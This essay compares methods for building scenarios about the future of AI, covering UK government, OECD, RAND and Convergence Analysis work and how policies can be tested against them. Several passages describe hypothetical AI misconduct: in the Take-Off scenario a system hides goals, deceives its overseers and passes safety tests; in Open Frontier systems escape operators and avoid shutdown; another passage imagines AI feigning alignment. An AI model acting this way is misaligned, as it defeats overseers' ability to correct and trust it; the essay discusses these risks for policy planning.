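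- **Diplomacy.** A major AI incident slows development. In the ending called Licensed Utopia, progress then continues steadily under control.
- **Arms Race.** The United States and China compete until China invades Taiwan, or they settle into lasting hostility.
- **Take-off.** AI speeds up its own development until it reaches superintelligence. In one ending AI systems try to consolidate their own power, and in the other, development is spread across more countries.

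In the Centre's projections, only the Take-off scenario reaches superintelligence, so eight of the ten endings describe a world without it. Those eight are still useful for testing policies that have to work before superintelligence exists. Only the two Take-off endings, which share a beginning, can be used to compare how different strategies would fare afterwards.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* plots its five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how far one developer dominates. This makes the scenarios easier to remember, but it partly defeats the purpose of the nine questions, because the researchers chose morphological analysis for its ability to handle more than two dimensions.

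The researchers mainly conclude that governments need to become more resilient. They warn that AI could speed up its own progress beyond what people can oversee, and that methods such as human feedback may fail on more capable models. They expect power to concentrate among those who control models, chips and data centres, and they worry especially about what this means for the EU. Open models could counteract this concentration, but only with strong defences against misuse.

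The researchers also conclude that scenarios without much disruption are "unlikely", although the project chose not to estimate probabilities. The conclusion may well be true, but the scenarios can't support it, because the researchers chose which futures to write about. This problem also affects their other lessons, though less severely, since a danger may recur across several scenarios just because the same people wrote them.

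The scenarios are also becoming dated. In Plateau, AI progress has largely flattened by late 2026, whereas actual progress has been very fast. AI could still stall later, but most of the detail in that scenario is now out of date. The researchers stopped adding new events in April 2025 and warned that even a month or two could change the picture substantially.

### A treaty among the uncertainties

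One of the nine uncertainties, the multilateral agreement, is also a policy that governments could choose. The map puts it in the columns, but officials deciding whether to negotiate such an agreement need it in the rows.

Suppose European officials want to know whether a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft would help. Governments are already cooperating in Diplomacy, and cooperation has already failed in Arms Race. The officials can't measure the treaty's effect by comparing the two scenarios, because they differ in other ways, including the incident that slows development in Diplomacy. The officials probably most want to know whether an offer to negotiate could have turned the arms race into something safer, and neither scenario shows this.

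The count of futures has the same problem. Of the 210 futures, 120 contain a binding agreement that includes the United States and China, and 90 don't. There are more with an agreement only because the rule about front-runners excludes combinations where there is no agreement, so the majority isn't evidence that such an agreement is likely.

For the EU, the agreement belongs partly in the rows and partly in the columns. By the Centre's definition, the EU can prevent an agreement by refusing to join, but can't create one alone. The factor could be split, so that the rows cover whether the EU proposes a treaty and what it offers in return, and the columns cover the uncertainty over whether the US and China would accept binding limits. Each cell would then hold a judgement of what happens under that combination. Guardrails and alignment need similar treatment, because governments can pay for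 research on both but can't be sure that it will succeed.

### Experts' ratings and four futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), a US team, used a survey to narrow down a far larger set of combinations. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* uses 14 factors, such as how suddenly AI improves, who builds it and how well governments cooperate. Four factors have four possible values and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian, commenting on the forum LessWrong as Kakili, explained that he wanted ratings because the list would otherwise be far too long.

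The team received 79 surveys that rated how likely each value was and 42 that rated its impact. It joined the values into pairs and averaged their scores. For example, AGI scored 0.51 for likelihood and a competitive, moderately fast transition scored 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. A clustering algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into groups with similar scores, from which Kilian and colleagues wrote four futures:

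- **Balancing Act.** Countries turn inward, AI stays fairly weak, and advanced AI is more than 40 years away.
- **Accelerating Change.** Several blocs compete, and power shifts from states to companies faster than institutions can adapt.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks.** Many modest AI systems interact across networks in ways that are hard to control.
- **Emergence.** AI improves suddenly during an arms race, within 20 years and outside the West. This future scored as the least likely of the four and had a very high impact.

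Averaging the ratings is the weak point, because it ignores how the values are related. Two values that each have a 50 per cent chance average 50 per cent, but the chance of both occurring is 25 per cent if they are unrelated and zero if they can't occur together. The ratings were also not really probabilities, because respondents judged each value separately. They gave 66 per cent to advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years, 43 per cent to a later date and 42 per cent to an earlier one. These add up to 151 per cent, though only one of the three can be right.

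The algorithm also grouped pairs by similar scores, not by whether they would happen in the same world. That may be why the four futures run neatly from mild to terrible. Under *AI Alternative Futures*, his post asking people to take part, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said it was his first. The approach still has an advantage over the Centre's private discussions because it produces numbers that another team can dispute. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) has since concentrated on structural risk, the harm that comes from the way AI and society reshape each other, as in Accelerating Change.

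### Influences that add up

The Centre treats a pair of answers as either possible or impossible, but most influences are weaker than that. Cross-impact balances, a method common in energy planning, let several weak influences add up. Experts score how strongly each value of one factor supports or hinders each value of another, for example from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write the total support for value l of factor j in scenario z as

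θ<sub>j,l</sub>(z) = Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> C<sub>i→j</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the value of factor i in the scenario, and C is the score for its influence on j. A scenario is consistent if every factor has its most supported value, with ties allowed.

For example, rivalry between the United States and China could escalate or calm. Using invented scores, automated research adds 2 to escalation and −2 to calm, while a multilateral agreement adds −3 to escalation and 3 to calm. In a future with both, escalation scores 2 − 3 = −1 and calm scores −2 + 3 = 1, so a story in which the rivalry escalates is inconsistent. If the lack of an agreement adds 1 to escalation and −1 to calm, a future with automated research and no agreement gives escalation 3 and calm −3, so escalation is consistent. The analyst repeats this check for every other factor.

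With this method, the Centre would have had to score how strongly an agreement restrains a race, and readers could have disagreed with the score. But the number of scores grows quickly as questions are added. Nine yes-or-no questions have 72 ordered pairs, and each pair needs four scores, which makes 288 judgements.

Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the test and still make a poor story. They also note that the method finds worlds that have settled into a balance and doesn't model a sudden break from one order to another. This seriously limits its use for superintelligence, because the most dangerous period might be such a break.

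### Paths and branch points

A government has to act before the world reaches any of these end states, so it also needs to know the paths that lead there. It can look for them with a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works backwards through the events that would have to happen first. Kilian and colleagues cite one for AI by Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett. In a very simple version, a catastrophe happens only if somebody builds superintelligence, its goals are dangerous and attempts to contain it fail. If each event had a 50 per cent chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of catastrophe would be one in eight.

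With a fault tree, planners can attach each policy to the event it is meant to prevent, which is harder to do with the Centre's stories. However, a fault tree can't produce a numerical estimate without probabilities that nobody agrees on. It also covers only the routes to one disaster, so it leaves out a policy's downsides in futures where nothing goes wrong.

Koichi Takahashi works forwards through a tree whose branch points are questions about AI's limits, such as whether it can improve its own structure and whether one system can get far ahead of the others. The answers lead to one dominant superintelligence, several rivals, an ecosystem of AI systems that nobody can stop, or AI that never reaches the human level. A tree needs fewer combinations because each question need appear only on the branches where it matters. With a tree, the Centre could have left out the alignment question when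 research isn't automated, instead of assuming that alignment had been solved.

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) recommends scenario network mapping, a looser way to map routes to human-level AI, partly because an earlier attempt to draw a conventional technology roadmap had failed. The method puts more weight on the links between developments than on the individual stories.

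### Scenarios from software

In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) use software to write the paths. They point out that morphological analysis and cross-impact balances produce end states without the events that lead to them. An analyst lists the actors, what each one wants and what each can do. The program then searches for chains of events in which every actor has a reason for what it does. Each chain must also affect something the user cares about and end differently from what people would normally expect. The program returns one chain for each distinct outcome and doesn't rank them.

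They tried this on possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from news reports up to the end of 2020. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events per story, the program found eight. Together, the eight included all three wars that broke out among these countries by the start of 2026 (Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel and Iran–United States) and two that didn't happen (Iran–Ukraine and Russia–United States).

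All three wars came from the seven pairs that the starting data already marked as tense or hostile. Picking five of those seven at random would have caught all three wars 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for picking five of all 15 pairs, so the result is much less impressive than it first looks. Abdelwahed and colleagues built the system after the wars, and they don't present the exercise as an independent test.

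The paths were less accurate than the endings. In the simplest story about Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did. In the Ukrainian story, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia. These errors matter because a policy to prevent a war has to interrupt the path that events take. In a second trial, on shipping, the program's stories covered the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

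The program can't include any event that the analyst didn't list. For wars, the analyst can make the list from a long historical record, but for superintelligence, somebody would have to write down in advance what a system much cleverer than themselves might do.

Ross and Ross replace the experts with one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They had it play five specialists who argued about Germany's energy transition. The specialists agreed on 15 factors with three values each and scored how the factors influence one another, and software then ran 10,000 simulations with random disturbances. The same model also played ten interest groups, which chose one path, and three modellers, who turned that path into numbers. Others can check every step in the transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words. Ross and Ross expect a new set of scenarios to take days instead of months.

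They report no comparison with a human panel. The 10,000 runs show how much the results change when the scores vary, but they can't reveal mistakes that all five specialists share. There may be many of these, because one model played all five. The interest groups were also told to prefer a path that reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, so it means little that they chose one.

AI can also help people judge existing scenarios. *Dialectical AI in Foresight* describes a trial in which international students used AI to evaluate complex scenarios. They agreed sooner on how likely the scenarios were, and tests showed gains in "futures literacy" (roughly, the ability to think well about possible futures). Quicker agreement isn't always an improvement, since people who consult the same AI might agree only because they have read the same arguments. Disagreement can also be informative. It was useful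 to learn that the experts and superforecasters who argued for months about extinction never converged.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a morphological analysis of humanity's distant future, gave AI a smaller role. The language model Claude generated arguments about whether each pair of values was compatible. People then scored the pairs from 0 to 3 and kept those that got at least 2. The Centre could use the same method to check its exclusions. A language model's arguments might well have revealed that the rule on open models contradicts its own pairing, or that AI able to automate research should also be able to manage office work. The researchers would still have to decide whether harmless open models are relevant enough to keep on the map.

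## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

The British government has built AI scenarios by much the same method as the Centre for Future Generations, and it wants officials to test their policies against them. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote a first set in 2023 and a replacement in 2026. The two editions show how quickly scenarios go out of date and what can get lost in a revision.

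### From 32 combinations to five stories

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grew out of preparations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The team consulted more than 70 experts but worked quickly, and warned that it might have missed some evidence. The scenarios start from five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

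The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) started with five uncertainties and gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. Removing the inconsistent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The published stories score each uncertainty from 1 to 5, and many of the scores lie between the two extremes.

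Voting is quick, but when people each pick the scenarios they find most interesting, the chosen scenarios can overlap. This seems to have happened with two of the winners, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". Both described very capable AI that was hard to evaluate or control, in a world with little cooperation. The team later merged them because they had too much in common.

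The 2023 set also had no future in which countries cooperated well. The highest score for cooperation was 3 out of 5, in the scenario where AI disappoints. The team nevertheless listed stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" policy, its term for a robust option. That may be right, but officials could use the set only to see what goes wrong without strong cooperation, not what countries would have to give up for it or how it might fail.

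### The 2026 edition

The new edition keeps the old uncertainties with small changes and adds a sixth, the loss of jobs to AI. The first set did not separate job losses from how widely people use AI, although a hospital could use AI on every ward and still employ as many nurses. The team rewrote the evidence and all the stories, but four of the five scenarios are recognisable updates of scenarios from 2023.

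Each factor is scored relative to what is plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in mid-2026, and there is still some crime at a security score of 5. A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that their products are affordable.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
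|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

- **Slow Burn.** Progress slows after 2028 for lack of chips, good data and better designs. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work. Businesses adopt it about as gradually as they once adopted electricity, and it adds little to growth.
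- **Open Frontier.** Progress slows here too, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and now and then an AI system escapes its operators and avoids shutdown.
- **Augmented Growth.** AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, but people stay in charge of most tasks. Dangerous incidents have led allies to agree on safety standards. Unemployment is stable and the economy booms.
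- **Transformation Economy.** AI is just as capable as in Augmented Growth, but two American companies dominate it and businesses use it to replace people. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit leaves Britain.
- **Take-Off.** AI speeds up its own development, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls access to them. The best system has picked up hidden goals in training, deceives the people who oversee it and controls critical services.

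Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful scenarios to compare, because they have the same capability score but very different results for ordinary people. Reading both makes it harder for an official to assume that the technology alone determines the outcome.

The merger of the two older scenarios removed two combinations found in the 2023 set. One paired very capable AI (a score of 5) with little use of it (2), and the other paired very capable AI with fairly good safety (4). Take-Off, now the only scenario that scores 5 for capability, also has the worst possible scores for security and cooperation, and nearly the highest for adoption. If a policy fails in Take-Off, an official therefore can't tell whether the cause was the power of the AI, its hidden goals or the arms race around it.

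A minister who wants to plan for extremely capable AI that does what its owners want will therefore find no scenario for it. The team acknowledges that capability could advance faster than adoption, because laws, habits and organisations may slow people's use of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect roughly that, but none of the five scenarios describes it.

### One policy in five futures

The Government Office for Science suggests six steps for anyone who uses the scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) presents them as recommendations to departments:

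- **Ask** how the department would meet its objectives in each scenario.
- **Plan** what to measure, so as to notice which future is approaching.
- **Test** whether the policy still works in each, and look for changes that help in several.
- **Consider** which scenario would be best, and how to bring it about.
- **Discuss** how people elsewhere in the world would see the same futures.
- **Identify** what Britain can influence, and whether the policy itself makes some scenario more likely.

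The last step is valuable because it reminds officials that a policy can change the future as well as cope with it. The guidance also recommends working backwards from a desirable future and testing plans against shocks. One such shock could be discovering that nobody can evaluate a general system in all its possible uses, after everybody has come to rely on safety checks.

Suppose Parliament barred companies from offering a new frontier model in Britain until the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had found it acceptably safe. The conditions below come from the scenarios, but the judgements are only illustrative.

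In the Slow Burn scenario, the law would work, because the Institute could keep up with the models. But it would achieve little, because defences mostly hold without it. The extra delay might even do some harm, since adoption is already so low that AI barely helps the economy.

In the Open Frontier scenario, the law would fail to achieve its main purpose. Anyone can download a capable model from abroad, and a criminal who removes its safeguards will not submit the modified model for retesting. Only law-abiding companies would bear the burden of testing.

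The Augmented Growth scenario suits the law best. The science of testing is good, and allies share standards, so a model that passed a test in the UK might not need a separate one in the EU. Some countries may be secretly breaking the standards, but a British law can't do much about that.

In Transformation Economy, the Institute would have only two main developers to deal with. But both are American and Britain has little bargaining power, so either could respond by releasing its models in Britain late or not at all. The law also doesn't address job losses, the greatest harm to people in this scenario, because a model that passes every safety test can still put accountants out of work.

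In the Take-Off scenario, the law could be dangerous. Britain gets limited access to the leading system several months after the US government, so a British test couldn't prevent an accident that began in America. The system would also probably pass the test, because it hides its goals skilfully and nobody can verify its reasoning. Officials who trusted the result might then connect the system to more critical services.

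The law is therefore a contingent option, with a strong case in only one of the five scenarios. In three of them, Open Frontier, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, Britain would be safer if hospitals, banks and power companies could switch off their AI and keep working. A rule requiring this might be more robust than the original law, though in Take-Off it would have to come before 2029, while people could still switch the AI off.

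### Scenarios without British policy

The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its scenarios so that officials could add their own. If a scenario already included a strict safety law, officials couldn't use it to test the effect of that law, because the scenario would already include the law's benefits.

The scenarios are supposed to exclude British government policy, but Augmented Growth, the scenario with the best safety and the strongest cooperation, seems to depend on it. In that scenario, safety standards are shared among allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so the British government must have agreed to them. AI has also improved public healthcare, which in Britain would require a long series of decisions by ministers and the National Health Service.

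Leaving policy out also makes the future look worse. The 2023 team admitted that a British government was implausibly passive if it did nothing until 2030, and it deliberately wrote no scenario that was mostly benign. It then commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the five scenarios with members of the public, who put safety first and found the opportunities harder to imagine than the risks. People might well react that way after discussing five troubled futures. A key finding of the 2026 edition is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm without government intervention. There is good independent evidence for the danger, but scenarios without intervention can't show how much intervention would help.

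A second baseline would fix some of this. As energy forecasters often do, the team could write a version of each scenario in which Britain carries out the policies it has already announced. Officials would then see what a new measure adds to existing plans, which is usually what they need to know.

### Scenarios without likelihoods

The Government Office for Science does not assign probabilities to the British scenarios either. It puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work and treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty. A figure such as "15 per cent for Take-Off" would suggest more precision than anyone's knowledge supports, and departments might then prepare only for the scenario rated most likely.

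But an official with a limited budget has to weight the scenarios. Without guidance, many people will treat all five as equally likely and prefer a policy that works in four of them. That would be a mistake if the fifth were the most probable or by far the most harmful. Equal weighting also makes the weight of each kind of future depend on how many scenarios the team happened to write about it. Slow progress gets two of the five, and Take-Off gets one.

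The 2026 report still implies that some scenarios are more likely than others. It expects frontier AI to remain highly concentrated in a few companies towards 2030, which makes Open Frontier less likely. Its foreword calls it "clear" that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, which fits poorly with Slow Burn. Rough verbal ratings of each scenario's likelihood, with reasons and disagreements, would be more honest than these hints and would still avoid false precision.

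### Four trajectories from the OECD

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on a single uncertainty, how capable AI becomes. The paper was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It describes AI with nine indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, on which a score of 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

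The paper estimates task lengths using data from METR, a research group that measures how long tasks take human experts and then finds the task length at which AI succeeds half the time.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Length of software task | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress Stalls** | About as capable as in 2025 | 4 hours | The speed of airliners after 1960 |
| **Progress Slows** | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics |
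| **Progress Continues** | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | 24 days | Computer chips |
| **Progress Accelerates** | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | Over a month | The cost of reading DNA |

The table extrapolates from the length of software tasks, which had been doubling about every seven months. Progress Continues keeps that pace, so length grows nearly 400 times in five years, after between eight and nine doublings. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling is 10 per cent faster than the one before. If that means each takes 10 per cent less time, all the doublings together take no more than 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, however many there are. Tasks would become infinitely long in under six years, so the formula can only roughly describe the early part of the curve.

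Each trajectory has two variants. Superintelligence, the eighth and last variant, scores above 5 on the seven indicators that aren't about robots or handling objects. Hobbs and colleagues explain how it might arise, for example through AI that helps with AI research, but they do not describe how it would affect a country.

They give no probabilities, but they report what the nine experts they interviewed expected. The experts mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, with low confidence, and all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. This is a sensible compromise that the British team could copy, although nine interviews are a small sample.

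The British and OECD scenarios agree closely about AI capability, but they are not independent. Hobbs advised the British team, one of the nine interviewees was from the AI Security Institute, and some sentences about what AI can do are almost identical in the two reports.

### Eight outcomes from RAND

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, starts close to where the other two end, by assuming that AGI is possible and will transform the world. It defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. After reading the literature, Pavel, Ke and colleagues drafted scenarios and revised them using 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. They looked for the futures with the largest effects rather than the most likely ones, because they argue that even a small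 chance of catastrophe deserves a plan.

The scenarios vary by how centralised AGI development is and by who gains power from it.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | Coalition of democracies | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leading developer** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

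The table's columns are outcomes, which makes it awkward for testing policy. A measure to strengthen America can't fail in a scenario defined by American success. Pavel and colleagues partly solve this by listing the assumptions behind each scenario. In the coalition of democracies, for instance, AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, so allies can let it spread among themselves. In The New '90s, it helps attackers more, so the US government takes control of it. Officials can look for evidence of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders without knowing who will win.

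RAND's set is also the only one of the three that includes an end to AGI development. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads the United States and China to sign a treaty with inspections. Because each suspects the other, both evade the treaty and continue to fund AGI research, though at a slower pace. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, war ends AGI development. Neither scenario resembles the well-enforced treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, so a government that used only RAND's scenarios would see two ways for a halt to go badly and none for it to succeed.

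| Set | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What it omits | Room for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, 2026** | Six uncertainties, from capability to cooperation | No new British policy, at least in principle | A halt, very capable AI that is safe or little used, likelihoods | Take-Off comes close in 2029, with a short outlook to 2040 |
| **OECD** | AI capability | Roughly the current balance between different abilities, in the four main trajectories | Who controls AI, and what it does to jobs and security | One variant out of eight, without its consequences |
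| **RAND** | Number of leading developers, and who gains power | AGI is possible and transformative | AI that falls short of AGI for technical reasons, likelihoods | Mentioned in The Wild Frontier, where reckless groups build it |

The three sets of scenarios complement each other reasonably well. A planner could take a level of capability from the OECD's, the state of the economy from the UK government's and a balance of power from RAND's. All three describe the lead-up to superintelligence in some detail, but cover little of how people would live with it or govern it for decades.

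### The slow scenarios and the events of 2026

By December 2026, AI had already passed the OECD's slowest trajectory, Progress Stalls, which allows for software tasks of four hours in 2030. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figure of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. That is three times the Progress Stalls level for 2030 and at most two doublings short of the level in Progress Slows.

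The same data suggest that the standard estimate of the pace was too low. The British report gives a task length of about 4 minutes for March 2024. Growing from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months is a 180-fold increase, or about one doubling every three months. The report warns that these tests cover a narrow kind of task and that AI still fails half the time, so they don't show that AI could do every 12-hour job. They are still a fair check on Progress Stalls, because the OECD used the same measure.

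AI is even further ahead of the scenarios in mathematics. In Progress Stalls, AI can do some university-level mathematics by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions about the equations of fluid flow. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the first of the British scenarios to include mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts, so a description meant for around 2029 or 2030 already fits current AI.

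Slow Burn fits the evidence better on cybersecurity, where it assumes that AI will outperform experts. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of only $168 for the newer model. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Slow Burn's assumption that defences will generally keep pace is less certain.

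In the slow scenarios, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, and skilled people remain better at open-ended tasks. The first prediction still holds, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) casts doubt on the second. It compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended research problems. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, and it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

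A slowdown is still possible. In Slow Burn, progress continues until 2028 and then slows, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. But AI at that plateau would now be more capable than either slow scenario describes. A department that uses Slow Burn should keep the idea of a slowdown but replace the list of what AI can't do.

The other uncertainties are much more open:

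- **Distribution.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed ones in December. The British report gave the same gap in June. In Transformation Economy it grows to 18 months, and in Open Frontier it nearly closes.
- **Security.** *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports a marked increase in attacks since September. Britain's cyber agency believes that good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly all of those it saw.
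- **Jobs and growth.** Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, puts employment in call centres 5.3 per cent below its 2023 peak. Yet American output per hour grew by only 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of the past two years.
- **Cooperation.** The United States and China are talking, but they have announced no limits on development.

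AI has become far more capable, but its measured effect on the economy has stayed modest. This gap may last, or it may precede a sudden change, as in Transformation Economy. The situation in late 2026 looks a lot like the combination of high capability and limited impact that the British team dropped when it merged two of its older scenarios.

### Do the scenarios change decisions?

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies, but it describes only one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. Staff examined what these scenarios would mean for patients, workers, fairness and the care system. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, sorted the transcripts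 by theme and used the results to refine the scenarios.

The case study explains the method well, but it doesn't name a policy that the department adopted, dropped or altered as a result. It is evidence that officials find the scenarios usable, but it doesn't show whether they made a better decision. The scenarios don't come with likelihoods, so the department's staff made their own judgement. They assumed that AI would be advanced and set aside both scenarios in which progress is slow. Events have so far supported them on capability, but they also left out Open Frontier, and a health service has good reason to consider a world in which anyone can download a powerful hacking tool.

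RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government on the day after somebody develops AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Such exercises can expose disagreements that officials didn't know they had, but they can't show which side is right, and a persuasive scenario might push everyone towards the same mistake.

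A better test would give the same draft policy to two randomly chosen groups of officials and let only one group use the scenarios. Independent judges who didn't know which group was which could then count the serious weaknesses each group found and check whether its revisions fixed them. The test couldn't measure how the policies would perform under superintelligence, but the government could at least learn whether spending an afternoon on the five scenarios is more useful than spending it on ordinary discussion.

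## Convergence Analysis's comparison of three strategies across scenarios

An official who has tested a policy in five futures still has to decide what to do if it works in two of them and fails in three. Convergence Analysis, the group that promotes scenario planning for AI, went further than most scenario teams by judging which strategy would be best in each future. In its study, SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compared three:

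- **Cooperative Development.** Several developers build advanced AI under national and international rules, and the responsible ones use their lead to build defences.
- **Strategic Advantage.** The United States or a small group of allies directs its AI companies and races to be first, much as in MIRI's national project.
- **Global Moratorium.** All countries slow or stop the most advanced AI, much as in MIRI's halt.

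### The grid

The study compares these strategies under two uncertainties. One is alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make powerful AI pursue the goals its developers intend, which the study rates from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods such as training on human feedback are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as tools for reading a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, they need fundamentally new ideas, or the problem has no solution.

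The other uncertainty is how long it will take before AI can fully replace a remote worker at any task that matters to the economy or to science. This milestone is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, so the grid is mainly about the approach to superintelligence. The researchers drew their judgements as a heat map, which comes to roughly this:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
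|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if AI is only two or three years away | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| **Moderate** | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| **Hard** | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least up to about ten years | Cooperative Development |

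Cooperative Development does best when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time. Many developers can then build trustworthy systems, and society can adopt better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases before the worst threats arrive. The strategy itself also carries the fewest risks, because no single project can cause a catastrophe by failing or being taken over by malicious actors.

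If less than five years remain, those defences may come too late, because a whole society has to adopt them, usually by legal and voluntary means, while an attacker needs only one working weapon. A central project could keep dangerous systems out of circulation. The researchers think racing also has fewer drawbacks when little time is left, because a country that starts decades early provokes its rivals without getting a secure lead.

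If alignment is moderately difficult, an AI system might pretend to share its developers' goals. Ordinary regulators would struggle to detect this, while a central project could spend as much as it liked on alignment research. If alignment is hard, any system powerful enough to win the race would turn against whoever built it. Only a moratorium helps in that case, unless AI is so far away that a moratorium would use up political support decades too early.

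The recommendation in the bottom right cell is the least convincing. If alignment is impossible, twenty extra years of cooperation won't solve it, and countries will eventually need the moratorium anyway. Cooperation makes sense there only as a starting point.

SammyDMartin and colleagues build two more uncertainties into the grid by assuming that AI will improve more suddenly if it arrives soon, and that attack will have a larger advantage over defence if alignment is hard or time is short. These assumptions keep the grid small but exclude some scenarios that matter. For example, the grid has no cell for a world where alignment is easy but biological weapons remain much easier to make than to stop.

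### From the grid to advice

SammyDMartin and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best in every scenario. Where circumstances allow, they lean towards Cooperative Development as a default because it is the easiest to switch away from. Governments could gradually tighten its rules until they amounted to a moratorium, or nationalise the leading companies. An arms race is much harder to call off. Countries could move from a moratorium to cooperation, but if chips kept improving during the moratorium, AI might then advance very suddenly.

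Flexibility is valuable only if governments learn that they are on the wrong path while they can still leave it. It is also less valuable now than when the study came out in December 2024. The study gave 2027 as an example of an extremely early arrival, and that is now next year. AI has since improved fast enough to make the right-hand column hard to believe, and Cooperative Development is not the best strategy in any cell of the left-hand column.

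The grid also assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. The researchers call the second assumption unrealistic. They think Cooperative Development would be the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. They also warn that a failed moratorium could be worse than none, because it would slow the most careful developers the most. The grid therefore shows which strategy a government should want if it could have any of them. A campaigner with one year and a small budget might reasonably work for a different one.

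### Readers' objections

The most important objection came from a reader who pointed out that nobody knows which cell we are in. Misaligned AI would do far more damage than an unnecessary delay, so even a modest chance that alignment is hard could justify a moratorium, unless the moratorium had a good chance of preventing safe AI forever. The same reader thought that Strategic Advantage required confidence that alignment is easy, that one's own side will win, and that its victory would be better than a rival's.

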